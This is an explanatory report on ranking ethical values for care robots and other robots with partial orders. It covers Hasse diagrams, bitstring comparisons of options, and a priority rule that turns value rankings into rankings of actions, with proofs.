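# Partial orders over ethical values in robot decision-making

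## What does it mean to put ethical values in a partial order?

A partial order over ethical values ranks them consistently but may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a robot's designers might believe that keeping a person alive matters more than keeping that person comfortable, but have no view on whether privacy matters more than freedom of choice. Their partial order would rank life above comfort and leave privacy and freedom of choice unranked relative to each other. The idea comes from order theory, a branch of mathematics. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how machines might act on moral standards, use it for robots that must respect several values at once.

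Such values can conflict in ordinary homes. In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, Draper and Sorell (2014) describe a case they presented to focus groups of older people and carers during a European project on robot companions. Louis, aged 75, lives at home with a care robot and falls about once a week. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who looked after him until he recovered, want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. Louis does not want them rushing round each time, because he can usually get up by himself. An alert would help keep him safe, but it would reduce his autonomy, which Draper and Sorell define as being able to set goals in life and choose the means, and his privacy, which they define as being able to pursue those goals unobserved.

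If a robot's designers don't specify how to resolve such conflicts, the robot will still favour some values over others. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) used AI models to generate 8,707 household scenes with several reasonable actions in each. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. They gave the scenes to ten vision-language models (AI models that take in images as well as text) of the kind roboticists use for planning. Without instructions about which value to prioritise, the models tended to choose actions that favoured safety or fitted in with people's routines over those that protected privacy. Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. When that value clashed with a model's default choice, the model picked a matching action between 13% and 25% of the time, while random picking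 would have scored about 20%. Most of these models are small, and training one of them on the scenes raised its score in the clashing cases from about 18% to 78%, which suggests that training can fix the weakness.

The best-known attempt to choose values for robots is fictional: Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second. These exceptions rank human safety above obedience and obedience above self-preservation. Because every pair of values is ranked, the laws form a total order.

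The sequence matters as much as the content. James McGrath and Ankur Gupta (2018), in *Writing a Moral Code*, discuss a comic from the web series xkcd that works through the other ways of arranging the laws, and they observe that the most catastrophic results come when obedience outranks the ban on harm. Three of the six possible arrangements have that feature. (Asimov himself did not always treat the ranking as strict. In "Runaround" a casually worded order and an unusually strong drive for self-preservation balance each other, and the robot runs in circles around the thing it was sent to fetch.)

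### Rankings, ties and gaps

Designers who have to defend their rankings to a resident and her family often cannot rank every pair of values. Suppose a care robot has four values: Life (keeping the resident alive), Autonomy, Privacy and Comfort. Its designers can defend putting Life first, since the resident must be alive to benefit from the other three. They can also defend putting Comfort last, because most adults will put up with some discomfort to run their own lives unwatched. But they find arguments both for and against ranking Autonomy above Privacy, and none that settles the question.

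Putting life at the top is a defensible assumption of the example, but other designers could reasonably put a different value there. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014), for example, gives priority to autonomy in its framework for frail older people who still have the capacity to decide for themselves.

Write A > B for "A outranks B". A collection of such rankings is a partial order if it meets two conditions:

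- No value outranks itself.
- Rankings carry over: if A > B and B > C, then A > C.

Together these conditions exclude cycles. Suppose a committee ranks Privacy over Comfort, Comfort over Autonomy, and Autonomy over Privacy. Chaining these rankings gives Privacy > Privacy, which is impossible, so the rankings do not form an order and the committee must withdraw at least one. Many textbooks use the symbol ≤, "ranks no higher than", and phrase the conditions a little differently, but the information is the same.

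The related terms differ in what they allow between two items.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial order | Consistent rankings, possibly with gaps | Life above Autonomy and Privacy, and both of these above Comfort |
| Total order | A partial order with no gaps | Life > Autonomy > Privacy > Comfort |
| Preorder | Like a partial order, except that distinct items may share a rank | The resident's safety and a visitor's safety share the top rank, above Comfort |
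| Tie | Two distinct items that share a rank in a preorder | The resident's safety and a visitor's safety count exactly alike |
| Incomparable pair | Neither item outranks the other, and they do not share a rank | Autonomy and Privacy |

Four values make six pairs. The care robot's designers have ranked five of those pairs and left one, Autonomy and Privacy, open. There are 219 partial orders on four named values, and only 24 of them are total. According to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook treatment of ordered sets, the number of partial orders climbs steeply as values are added, and nobody has a closed formula for its growth. Every total order ranks Autonomy against Privacy, so designers who insist on one would have to put into the robot a judgement that they cannot defend.

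A gap between two values is different from a tie, because only ties carry over from pair to pair. Suppose the designers add Thrift (saving electricity), rank it below Life, and leave it unranked against everything else. Thrift is then incomparable with both Autonomy and Comfort. If incomparable values were tied, Autonomy would be tied with Thrift and Thrift with Comfort, so Autonomy would be tied with Comfort. But the designers ranked Autonomy above Comfort.

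### How to read a Hasse diagram

A Hasse diagram draws a partial order with as few lines as possible. A line joins two items only when one ranks above the other and no third item ranks between them. The higher-ranked item goes further up the page.

The care robot's list has five entries: Life over Autonomy, Life over Privacy, Life over Comfort, Autonomy over Comfort, and Privacy over Comfort. The diagram needs no line for Life over Comfort, because Autonomy and Privacy both rank between those two values. The other four entries become lines that form a diamond, with Life at the top, Comfort at the bottom, and Autonomy and Privacy at the sides. No line connects Autonomy and Privacy, because the list doesn't rank either over the other.

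One value outranks another if the lines in the diagram form a path that only goes up from the second value to the first. Life outranks Comfort, although no line joins them directly, because a path goes up from Comfort through Autonomy to Life. Neither Privacy nor Autonomy outranks the other, because the paths between them change direction, either going down to Comfort and back up or going up to Life and back down.

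McGrath and Gupta give a narrower rule, under which one node has priority over another if and only if it stands above it and an edge connects the two. In the diamond, no edge connects Life directly to Comfort, so this rule gives Life no priority over Comfort, even though ranking Life above Comfort is probably the least controversial part of the order. The wording appears to be a slip, because the same paragraph of their article compares rows of 0s and 1s by a transitive test.

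 A programmer who coded the rule as it stands, however, would leave a hole in the robot's priorities.

A value's height in the diagram shows that it outranks another only when lines lead down from it to the other. Autonomy and Privacy are side by side in the diamond, but moving Privacy up a little would not change the ordering. Thrift, which is connected only to Life, could be drawn level with Autonomy or with Comfort and would be unranked against both either way. McGrath and Gupta do give rows a meaning. They suggest that twins' lives belong on the same row for a parent who has no basis for putting one before the other. A tie fits that case better, because the parent presumably thinks the two lives equal in worth. A preorder can represent a tie by putting both names at a single node. Placing them on the same row would not show that they are tied, because unranked items often share a row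 by accident.

### The case for ranking in advance

McGrath, a scholar of religion, and Gupta, a computer scientist, both at Butler University, proposed using Hasse diagrams to set out the priorities of humans and robots. They mainly argue that people should order their values before they face a hard case. They also use a story from the *Analects* of Confucius to explain moral disagreement. A governor praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. On their reading, both men valued family loyalty and impartiality but ranked them differently, and people who notice this about their own disputes can at least argue about the ranking.

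The other part is that a driver has no time to deliberate when someone steps into the road, and acts on whatever priorities are already in place. A driverless car can react faster, but only by following instructions that somebody wrote beforehand. Omitting those instructions is still an ethical choice, because a car that cannot tell one pedestrian from another treats all lives as equal.

For robots, the thesis is nearly true by definition, since McGrath and Gupta define a robot as an agent whose values and priorities cannot change. Designers may not be able to foresee enough situations, which is a harder problem. McGrath and Gupta give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a relative to hospital, an exception that the rules of the road do not spell out. They also concede that ranking values does not make the ranking moral, and that people who agree on a ranking may still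 interpret its values differently.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) gives each user an "ethical profile", a set of ethical dispositions with a separate partial order for each context. The priorities are set in advance but can vary with the situation. The definition allows some dispositions to be left unranked against each other, but the two sample profiles, for users named Alice and Bob, each rank all six dispositions from highest to lowest.

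McGrath and Gupta's argument is also a reason not to leave values unranked. They want a hierarchy because it gives clarity at the moment of decision, and an unranked pair gives none. Designers who leave Autonomy and Privacy unranked are being candid about which rankings they can defend, but they leave the robot without an instruction in some cases.

### Values are not actions

The diamond ranks values, but a robot has to choose among actions, and ranking Life above Privacy does not by itself settle what it should do when Louis falls. It could alert the family at once, help him up and tell nobody, or help him up and send an alert only if he is still on the floor after ten minutes. Each action respects some values and sets back others. Two of them may protect his life equally well, and then the robot cannot choose between them on the basis of Life alone. Deriving an order over actions from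 an order over values requires a further rule, and different rules can produce different results from the same diamond.

A ranking of values is easy to confuse with a ranking of actions when each action stands for one value. Han and colleagues label every candidate action with the value it prioritizes, which suits a test of what models prefer, but most real options involve a mixture of values.

Two terms describe what an order over actions can deliver. A greatest option beats every other available option. A maximal option is one that no other available option beats. The difference shows up when there are gaps. Suppose a frail resident wants to walk to the shop alone, and going without a location tracker would endanger her life, so the designers exclude that. Three options remain, all equally safe and equally comfortable:

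- The robot unlocks the door and tracks her, which respects Autonomy but not Privacy.
- It keeps the door locked and its cameras off, which respects Privacy but not Autonomy.
- It keeps the door locked and its cameras on, which respects neither.

Locking her in under observation ranks below both alternatives, since each does better on one value and no worse on any other. The diamond does not rank the tracked walk against the unobserved afternoon at home, so both are maximal and there is no greatest option.

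A robot choosing from a finite list always has at least one maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. To find one, the robot can start with any option and keep moving to one that beats its current choice. Because an order contains no cycles, it never returns to an option it has left, so it must eventually stop at a maximal one. There may be more than one maximal option if the order leaves some pairs of options unranked.

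## How do bitstrings describe a robot's options, and how are they compared?

A bitstring is a row of 0s and 1s. The care robot's designers describe each option with one digit per value, using 1 if the option respects that value and 0 if it does not. If the digits stand for Life, Autonomy, Privacy and Comfort, in that order, the string 1101 describes an option that protects the resident's life, lets her do as she chooses, intrudes on her privacy and leaves her comfortable. Four digits allow 16 strings, from 0000 to 1111.

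When the frail resident wants to walk to the shop alone, the robot has four options, counting the untracked walk that the designers excluded as too dangerous.

| String | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 1101 | Unlocks the door and tracks her |
| 1011 | Keeps the door locked and the cameras off |
| 1001 | Keeps the door locked and the cameras on |
| 0111 | Unlocks the door and lets her go untracked |

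Different actions can have the same string. If the robot keeps her in with the cameras off, it might play her some music or read her the newspaper, and both actions would have the string 1011. A method that compares only the strings has to treat those two actions as tied.

### Two ways to compare strings

The componentwise order compares two strings digit by digit. One string beats another if it has a 1 in at least one position where the other has a 0, and never has a 0 where the other has a 1. If each string has a 1 where the other has a 0, the two are incomparable. In symbols, x beats y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ in every position i and xᵢ > yᵢ in at least one, where xᵢ is the digit of x in position i.

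The dictionary order compares two strings at the first position from the left where they differ. The string with a 1 there ranks higher, whatever digits follow. In symbols, x ranks above y if there is a position k where xₖ > yₖ and the two strings agree in every position before k. A dictionary likewise puts "carton" before "castle" because the words first differ at the third letter, and r comes before s.

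Both orders rank 1011 above 1001 because the strings differ only on Privacy, where 1011 has a 1. The componentwise order leaves the tracked walk (1101) and the unobserved afternoon (1011) incomparable, but the dictionary order ranks the tracked walk higher because it has a 1 for Autonomy, the first value on which the two strings differ.

Now suppose the pavements are icy and the resident has been dizzy all morning. A tracker can't stop her from falling, so the tracked walk drops to 0101. Staying at home unobserved drops to 0011, because she could collapse without anyone knowing. Only staying at home with the cameras on still protects her life, and its string remains 1001.

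| Pair | Componentwise order | Dictionary order |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 and 0101 | Incomparable | 1001 wins |
| 1001 and 0011 | Incomparable | 1001 wins |
| 0101 and 0011 | Incomparable | 0101 wins |

The componentwise order does not use the designers' ranking of the values, so it cannot rule out the walk on the ice even though they put Life above everything else. The dictionary order protects her life, but it also ranks the icy walk above the unobserved morning, which requires Autonomy to outrank Privacy, something the designers never agreed to. A rule that used exactly their five rankings would rank more pairs than the componentwise order and fewer than the dictionary order.

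Rearranging the digits doesn't affect the componentwise order, but it can change which option ranks higher in the dictionary order. Each of the 24 total orders on the four values gives a different dictionary order. An option that wins componentwise also wins in all 24, because it has the better digit wherever the two options differ. If each option does better on some value, either can win, depending on which of the values where they differ comes first. The componentwise order therefore ranks one option above another exactly when all 24 dictionary orders do. People who rank the four values in completely different ways could all accept the componentwise rankings, as long as they agreed on the digits.

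### A componentwise order with a dictionary's name

McGrath and Gupta call their bitstrings lexical rather than numerical and liken their ordering to that of words in a dictionary, but their two examples use a componentwise order. They place 1011 above 1001 because no digit of 1011 is smaller than the matching digit of 1001, and they call 0101 and 0011 incomparable because each has a larger digit somewhere. In a dictionary order, any two different strings can be compared, and 0101 ranks above 0011 because it has a 1 in the second position, where they first differ. McGrath and Gupta may have meant only that both methods match digits by position.

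McGrath and Gupta's diagram fits their examples but not their description. It is a public-domain drawing of a hypercube, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, which can serve as the Hasse diagram of the componentwise order on four digits. In that diagram, 1111 is at the top and 0000 at the bottom, with rows of four, six and four strings between them. Each of the 32 lines joins a string to one above it that has a single 0 changed to a 1. A Hasse diagram of the dictionary order would be a single column of 16 strings. McGrath and Gupta do not say what their digits stand for, but if each stands for a value, the hypercube's nodes are options, whereas the nodes of the care robot's diamond are values.

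Most programming languages compare text strings in dictionary order by default, so a programmer who took the dictionary analogy literally could get that order without writing extra code. On a dry day, the robot would then always unlock the door and track the resident, and it would never report that two of her values conflicted. The designers would have ranked Autonomy above Privacy just by listing it first. If they had listed Privacy first, the same program would keep her indoors with the cameras off.

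### How many pairs each order leaves open

Sixteen strings make 120 pairs. For one string to rank at least as high as another in the componentwise order, each position must have a 0 in both strings, a 1 in both, or a 1 in the first and a 0 in the second. With three possibilities in each of four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The strings are identical in 2⁴ = 16 of these, which leaves 65 ranked pairs. The other 55 pairs are incomparable. The dictionary order ranks all 120 pairs because any two different strings have a first position where they differ.

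The same calculation works for any number of values. One option beats another componentwise if it respects every value that the other respects and at least one more. In the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *A001047* gives the number of pairs of sets in which one is a proper subset of the other, and *A016269* gives the number in which neither contains the other.

| Number of values | Pairs of strings | Ranked componentwise | Left open | Share ranked |
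|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 120 | 65 | 55 | 54% |
| 6 | 2,016 | 665 | 1,351 | 33% |
| 8 | 32,640 | 6,305 | 26,335 | 19% |
| 10 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 465,751 | 11% |

These shares count every possible pair of strings once, and real options may not be spread so evenly. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examined 51 real datasets on subjects from medicine to sport, each with 3 to 21 attributes. After converting the attributes to 0s and 1s, Şimşek found that in about half of all pairs, on average, one item was at least as good as the other on every attribute. The figure ranged from 7% to 100% across the datasets and includes identical pairs. The average is probably this high because good features often go together. Larger houses, for example, usually have more bedrooms.

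A care robot's options may be harder to rank, since its designers need an order mainly for cases where values conflict. After the robot discards every option that another one beats, the componentwise order cannot rank any of the differing strings that remain. With four values, six strings could remain, because none of the six strings with exactly two 1s beats another. With ten values, all 252 strings with exactly five 1s could remain.

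### The dictionary order as a weighted sum

A robot can also produce the dictionary order by adding up points. Suppose an option earns 8 points for respecting Life, 4 for Autonomy, 2 for Privacy and 1 for Comfort. The tracked walk (1101) scores 13, the unobserved afternoon (1011) scores 11, the watched afternoon (1001) scores 9 and the untracked walk (0111) scores 7. Ranking all 16 strings by score gives the dictionary order because each value earns more points than all the values after it combined. For example, an option that respects Life earns at least 8 points, while one that doesn't earns at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

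These scores are also the strings' values as binary numbers. For strings of equal length, dictionary order and numerical order are therefore the same, so McGrath and Gupta's contrast between "lexical" and "numerical" disappears.

Many other weights give the same order. In a study of consumer choice, *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) prove a general condition for this. When the digits are 0 and 1, a weighted sum reproduces a dictionary order if and only if each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it. Weights of 100, 10, 5 and 1 meet this condition. Weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 do not, because an option that respects only Life (1000) scores 5 and ranks below one that respects everything else (0111), which scores 6. Since different weights can give the same ranking, an 8 for Life and a 4 for Autonomy do not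 mean that life matters twice as much, and Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading the numbers that way.

Unsuitable weights can be hard to detect from a robot's choices. When Şimşek fitted weighted sums to the 0-and-1 versions of the datasets, on average only 17% of the fitted models had weights that met the condition. But deciding by the most heavily weighted attribute on which two items differed gave the same result as the full sum in 93% of pairs. A robot with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 could similarly pass most tests and go wrong only when one option satisfies a greater value and the other satisfies several lesser ones. Its designers should test those cases, starting with 1000 against 0111.

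No choice of weights can leave Autonomy and Privacy unranked, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Giving both values 2 points makes the tracked walk and the unobserved afternoon tie at 11 instead of leaving them unranked.

### What a digit leaves out

A digit records whether an option respects a value, but not to what degree. A hallway camera and a bathroom camera both set the Privacy digit to 0. McGrath and Gupta raise the same problem with Asimov's First Law, which gives no guidance when some harm is unavoidable. A surgical robot must cut a patient's skin to remove a cancer, but leaving the cancer also harms the patient. A "no harm" digit would be 0 whether or not the robot operated, so the robot would need to know which harm is greater.

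The bitstrings also omit the number of people affected. If every path open to a driverless car will kill someone, the Life digit is 0 whether a path kills one pedestrian or five. McGrath and Gupta ask whether the number of deaths alone should decide such a case, but with a single Life digit, that number cannot affect the comparison.

A digit also doesn't record how likely an outcome is. McGrath and Gupta discuss a scene from the film *I, Robot* in which two cars have sunk and a robot can rescue only one of the people trapped in them. The robot estimates a 45% chance of survival for the detective Del Spooner and 11% for a girl, so it saves Spooner. Either rescue saves one person and leaves the other, so both options would have the same Life digit. Spooner thinks the robot should have saved the girl anyway. A bitstring with one digit for Life doesn't include the odds the robot used or any reason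 to put a child first.

Designers can account for some of this by setting a threshold for a digit. They might write 1 for Life if the chance of serious injury is below 1 in 1,000. An outing with a risk of 0.9 in 1,000 would get a 1, while an outing with a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 would get a 0, the same digit as one with a risk of 1 in 2. Replacing the digits with measured amounts would avoid this sudden jump, but the designers would then have to decide whether a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on another.

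A robot's designers could also give a value more than one digit. Life might have one digit for "no serious risk of death" and another for "no risk of minor injury", and the two need not be next to each other. Kohli and Jedidi describe a shopper who uses brand twice, first putting Dell notebooks ahead of all others and then, after comparing prices, preferring a Compaq to an unknown make. Designers could similarly put the risk of death first and the risk of a bruised knee below Privacy, which would suit a resident who would rather have the occasional bruise than live under a camera. Strict priorities that split an attribute in this way seem to be common, at least among shoppers. In Kohli and Jedidi's sample of people judging personal computers, two-thirds used some version of a dictionary rule, but only one in five used the standard version, which deals with one attribute completely before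 turning to the next.

### Filling in the digits

Before the robot can compare whole strings, someone or something has to judge every entry. Three options and four values require 12 judgements, and neither order helps with any of them. (A robot that uses the dictionary order can put off judging Comfort until two options tie on everything else, but it still has to judge each digit before comparing it.)

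Some digits depend on how the designers define a value. The tracked walk gets a 0 for Privacy under Draper and Sorell's definition because the resident is observed. If privacy instead means the resident's control over who observes them, and the resident has agreed to wear the tracker, the digit becomes 1. The tracked walk is then 1111, which beats the other three options under both orders, so no conflict remains.

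Other entries depend on sensors, such as whether the resident is dizzy or the pavement is icy. McGrath and Gupta largely set sensor errors aside to concentrate on what an algorithm should output for a given input. But they point out that people trust a calculator's answer even when they typed in the wrong figures, and a robot's verdict could inspire the same misplaced trust.

A single wrong digit can cause a worse mistake under the dictionary order than under the componentwise order. Suppose 1011 should beat 1001, so that the robot keeps the resident indoors with the cameras off. Under the componentwise order, one error could make the two strings identical or incomparable, but it would take at least two to make 1001 win. Under the dictionary order, one is enough. If the robot wrongly enters a 0 for Life in 1011, it compares 0011 with 1001 and turns the cameras on. Designers who choose the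 dictionary order therefore need to be especially sure of the leftmost digit, because an error there can override correct judgments about all the other values.

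## How does an order over values become an order over actions?

The care robot's designers need a rule that uses only the five rankings they accept. *Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) sets out such a rule, which this report calls the priority rule. An English version, *Dealing with differentiated modalities of the Good*, came out in 2022.

Gervois and colleagues start by objecting to machines that choose by adding up utilities. A sum lets any value make up for any other, so enough small pleasures (their example is a doctor handing out chocolates) can outweigh a life. The componentwise order has the opposite fault: it never lets one value override another. The priority rule lies between the two. Gervois and colleagues give each action a number for each value, but the rule only uses which of two actions has the higher number, so it works unchanged on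 bitstrings.

### Building the rule in three steps

Gervois and colleagues begin with one value ranked above another. If Life outranks Autonomy, an action that does better on Life beats one that does better on Autonomy, provided it does at least as well on every remaining value. On the icy morning, staying in with the cameras on (1001) and walking with the tracker (0101) differ only on Life and Autonomy, so staying in wins, however much the walk would do for the resident's autonomy.

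The designers could apply this step to each of their five rankings and chain the results together, but 16 of the 120 pairs of strings would remain open. One of them is 1001 against 0111, the untracked walk. Staying in is better for Life, but the walk is better for both Autonomy and Privacy. Chaining can't settle this pair because each link from a better string to a worse one either swaps a respected value for a single lower one or gives up a value for nothing. The number of 1s therefore never rises along a chain, and 1001 has two 1s while 0111 has three.

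The next step allows one value to outweigh several. One action now ranks above another if it does better on some value that outranks every value on which it does worse. Life outranks both Autonomy and Privacy, so 1001 now ranks above 0111, and the designers no longer have to exclude the untracked walk by hand.

Gervois and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it means that no number of lower values can override a higher one. Someone could agree that life outranks autonomy, privacy and comfort individually and still doubt that it outranks all three together. In the care-robot example, eight pairs depend on this step, and all eight set Life against at least two lower values.

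The last step covers cases with several values on the winning side. The care robot never needs it, because Life outranks every other value, but a cleaning robot might. Its designers have agreed on only two rankings, Safety over Speed and Privacy over Thrift, and it has to compare 1100 with 0011, where the digits stand for Safety, Privacy, Speed and Thrift in that order. Neither Safety nor Privacy outranks both Speed and Thrift, so the rule for one value over many doesn't rank the two. The full rule ranks 1100 higher, because each value favouring 0011 is outranked by one favouring 1100.

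Gervois and colleagues think this step makes the superiority of higher values even more absolute. But it arguably doesn't commit the designers to anything new. They already accept that 1100 beats 0110, because Safety outranks Speed, and that 0110 beats 0011, because Privacy outranks Thrift. If the ranking of actions is transitive, 1100 must beat 0011. The same argument works in general, because one can start with the winner's string and replace its values one at a time, each with the lower values it outranks, until the loser's string is left.

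To write the finished rule in symbols, let a(v) be the digit of action a on value v, and let u ≻ w mean that value u outranks value w. The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

a beats b ⇔ ∃v: a(v) > b(v), and ∀w: if b(w) > a(w), then ∃u: u ≻ w and a(u) > b(u)

In words, a must do better than b on at least one value, and for every value on which b does better, a must do better on some higher-ranked value. That higher-ranked value can be different for each value on which b does better, as with Safety and Privacy for the cleaning robot.

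### The care robot's sixteen strings

The icy walk (0101) is better for Autonomy, and the unobserved morning indoors (0011) is better for Privacy. Life and Comfort are the same for both. The walk would rank higher only if a value on which it does better outranked Privacy. Autonomy is the only such value, and the designers have not ranked it above Privacy. They have not ranked Privacy above Autonomy either, so neither action ranks above the other.

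Option 1000 ranks above 0111 because Life outranks all three values that favour 0111. Keeping the resident alive is therefore preferred to respecting her other three values, even when it means respecting none of them.

If two strings differ on Life, the one that does better on Life ranks higher. If they tie on Life and only one of them does better on Autonomy or Privacy, that string ranks higher, because both values outrank Comfort. If they tie on all three higher values, they are ranked by Comfort. The only unranked pairs are those that tie on Life, with one string better on Autonomy and the other better on Privacy. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such pairs, because the shared Life digit and each string's Comfort digit can be 0 or 1.

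| Rule | Pairs ranked | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|
| Componentwise order | 65 | 55 |
| One value over one, with chaining | 104 | 16 |
| Priority rule | 112 | 8 |
| Dictionary order | 120 | 0 |

The resulting order is close to a single column. *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* (van Benthem and Grossi, 2011) includes a diagram of the order that the same rule gives for three properties when two of them, unranked relative to each other, both rank above the third. The diagram is a line of strings that splits in two in the middle and then rejoins. The care robot's order is two copies of this diagram, one on top of the other, because Autonomy, Privacy and Comfort have the same arrangement once Life is fixed.

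| Position | Life respected | Life not respected |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1111 | 0111 |
| Second | 1110 | 0110 |
| Middle, one strand | 1101, then 1100 | 0101, then 0100 |
| Middle, other strand | 1011, then 1010 | 0011, then 0010 |
| Next to last | 1001 | 0001 |
| Last | 1000 | 0000 |

Every string in the "Life respected" column ranks above every string in the other column. Within each column, strings rank from top to bottom, except that strings in one of the two middle strands are unranked against strings in the other. This leaves four unranked pairs in each column, eight in total.

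On a dry day, the tracked walk (1101) and the unobserved afternoon (1011) remain the two maximal options, and each now also ranks above the untracked walk. On the icy morning, staying in with the cameras on (1001) ranks above both alternatives, so it is the greatest option even though those two remain unranked against each other.

### Why the rule gives a partial order

A second description of the rule makes the proofs easier. Among the values on which actions A and B differ, a top difference is one that no other outranks. A beats B exactly when they differ on at least one value and every top difference favours A. If a top difference favoured B, no value favouring A could outrank it, so A would not beat B under the rule as first stated. Conversely, every other value on which they differ is outranked by a top difference, so if all the top differences favour A, each value favouring B is outranked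 by one favouring A.

Two actions cannot beat each other, because any two that differ have at least one top difference, and it favours only one of them.

The order over actions is also transitive, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. To prove this, we can list every value on which a differs from b or b differs from c, and call a listed value topmost if no other listed value outranks it. If a and b differ on a topmost value, it is a top difference for them, so a does better than b on it. Likewise, if b and c differ on it, b does better than c. At least one of these pairs differs on each topmost value, and a pair that doesn't differ is level, so a does better than c on every topmost value. Any value on which c does better than a must be on the list, since a and c would otherwise be level on it. It can't be topmost, so some topmost value outranks it. Since a does better than c on that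 topmost value, every objection to a has an answer, and a beats c.

The two orders from bitstring comparison are special cases. If the designers rank no values at all, a gain on one value can't make up for a loss on another, so the winner must do at least as well on every value. This is the componentwise order. If they rank every pair of values, the highest-ranked value on which two strings differ determines the winner, which gives the dictionary order. Gervois and colleagues point out that a total order is useful for getting the machine to settle on a single action, but that permitting only one action may be too restrictive for an ethical system.

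Designers can add rankings later without reversing any verdict, because a new ranking can answer a previously unanswered objection but can't undo an answer already given. If the care robot's designers agree that Autonomy outranks Privacy, the eight open pairs are settled and the other 112 stay as they were. Withdrawing a ranking may remove some verdicts, but it can't reverse any.

All of this requires consistent rankings of the values. Gervois and colleagues show what can happen when four values form a cycle. To apply their example to the care robot, suppose a committee ranks Life over Autonomy, Autonomy over Comfort, Comfort over Privacy, and Privacy over Life. Compare 1001, which respects Life and Comfort, with 0110, which respects Autonomy and Privacy. Life outranks Autonomy and Comfort outranks Privacy, so 1001 beats 0110. But Privacy outranks Life and Autonomy outranks Comfort, so 0110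 also beats 1001. A robot that kept switching to the better of the two would never stop switching. Someone with such preferences could also be led to pay for each switch and end up where they began, which philosophers call a money pump.

A cycle of three values can produce a cycle of three actions, each beating the next, though it cannot make two actions beat each other.

Rankings that aren't transitive cause problems even without a cycle. For example, McGrath and Gupta's edge-only wording leaves out Life over Comfort, so the robot would rank 1000 above 0100 and 0100 above 0001 but be unable to rank 1000 against 0001. Programmers can avoid this by having the software add every ranking implied by the others before it compares any actions.

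### What every complete ranking would agree on

A linear extension is a total order that keeps every ranking the designers made and fills in the missing ones. The care robot's diamond has two, Life > Autonomy > Privacy > Comfort and Life > Privacy > Autonomy > Comfort. Either could serve as a dictionary order. The two dictionary orders rank 112 pairs of strings the same way and 8 in opposite ways. The priority rule leaves exactly those 8 pairs unranked.

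For any partial order over a finite set of values, the priority rule ranks one action above another if and only if every linear extension of that order, used as a dictionary order, does too.

If a beats b by the priority rule, then a also beats b in the dictionary order for any linear extension. The first value in the extension on which a and b differ decides the dictionary order. No other value on which they differ can outrank it, because that value would have come earlier in the extension. The deciding value is therefore a top difference, so it favours a.

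For the other direction, suppose a does not beat b. If their strings are the same, no dictionary order separates them. If they differ, some value v favours b and is not outranked by any value favouring a. We can build a linear extension that lists all the values that outrank v, then v, then everything else. This is possible because anything that outranks a value in the first group also outranks v, so it is in that group too. None of the values before v favours a, so the first value on which a and b differ favours b. This means b wins in this dictionary order, so the linear extensions do not all favour a.

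For example, the unobserved afternoon is better for Privacy than the tracked walk, and only Life ranks above Privacy. If Life is listed first and Privacy second, the afternoon wins, so the tracked walk does not win under every order.

The earlier result about the componentwise order and the 24 total orders is the case of the theorem with no rankings. The theorem also lets designers defend the robot's verdicts. People who accept the five rankings but disagree about Autonomy and Privacy can all accept those 112 verdicts, if they agree on the digits and would decide by the most important difference. Someone who would trade a very small risk to life for a lot of privacy has no reason to accept them.

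One action must rank above another only when all the extensions agree that it does. *Preference Queries* (Chomicki, 2002), which concerns ranking the results of database searches, combines a partial order of priorities differently. It follows each path through the priority graph from top to bottom and accepts a preference if at least one path gives it. The diamond has one path through Autonomy and another through Privacy. The tracked walk beats the unobserved afternoon on one path and loses to it on the other, so under this method each would beat the other. That may be tolerable in a search engine, but it would give a care robot contradictory instructions.

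To compare two actions by the priority rule, a robot only has to check the values favouring one against the values favouring the other. With ten values, that is at most 25 pairs. The robot doesn't need to go through the linear extensions one by one, of which there are 3,628,800 when the ten values have no rankings.

*Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages Based On Lexicographic Models* (Wilson and George, 2024) proves that if two lists of attributes, each used as a dictionary order, both rank one option at least as high as another, then the list made by joining them also ranks it at least as high. So if two relatives write separate priority lists that give the same verdict on a pair of options, putting one list after the other preserves that verdict.

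### Earlier forms of the rule

Before the rule was used in machine ethics, computer scientists were already using a version of it to prove that programs eventually stop. Martin, in *A Geometrical Approach to Multiset Orderings*, credits this use to Dershowitz and Manna. In their ordering, one collection ranks above another if you can turn the first into the second by removing one or more items and adding only items that rank below something you removed. If an option is treated as the collection of values it respects, removing Life from 1001 and adding Autonomy and Privacy gives 0111, so 1001 ranks higher, as it does under the priority rule. Martin also notes that the ordering becomes the dictionary order when the items are finite in number and totally ordered.

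Logicians arrived at the rule by asking how to combine several preference orders when some take priority over others. In *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) generalise the dictionary order. They prove that this rule is the only way of combining preferences that meets a set of natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow set for combining voters' rankings. They also show that two operations are enough to express any set of priorities. The operation "but" puts one order ahead of another, and "on the other hand" puts two side by side. In the diamond, Life is ahead of Autonomy and Privacy, which are side by side and both ahead of Comfort.

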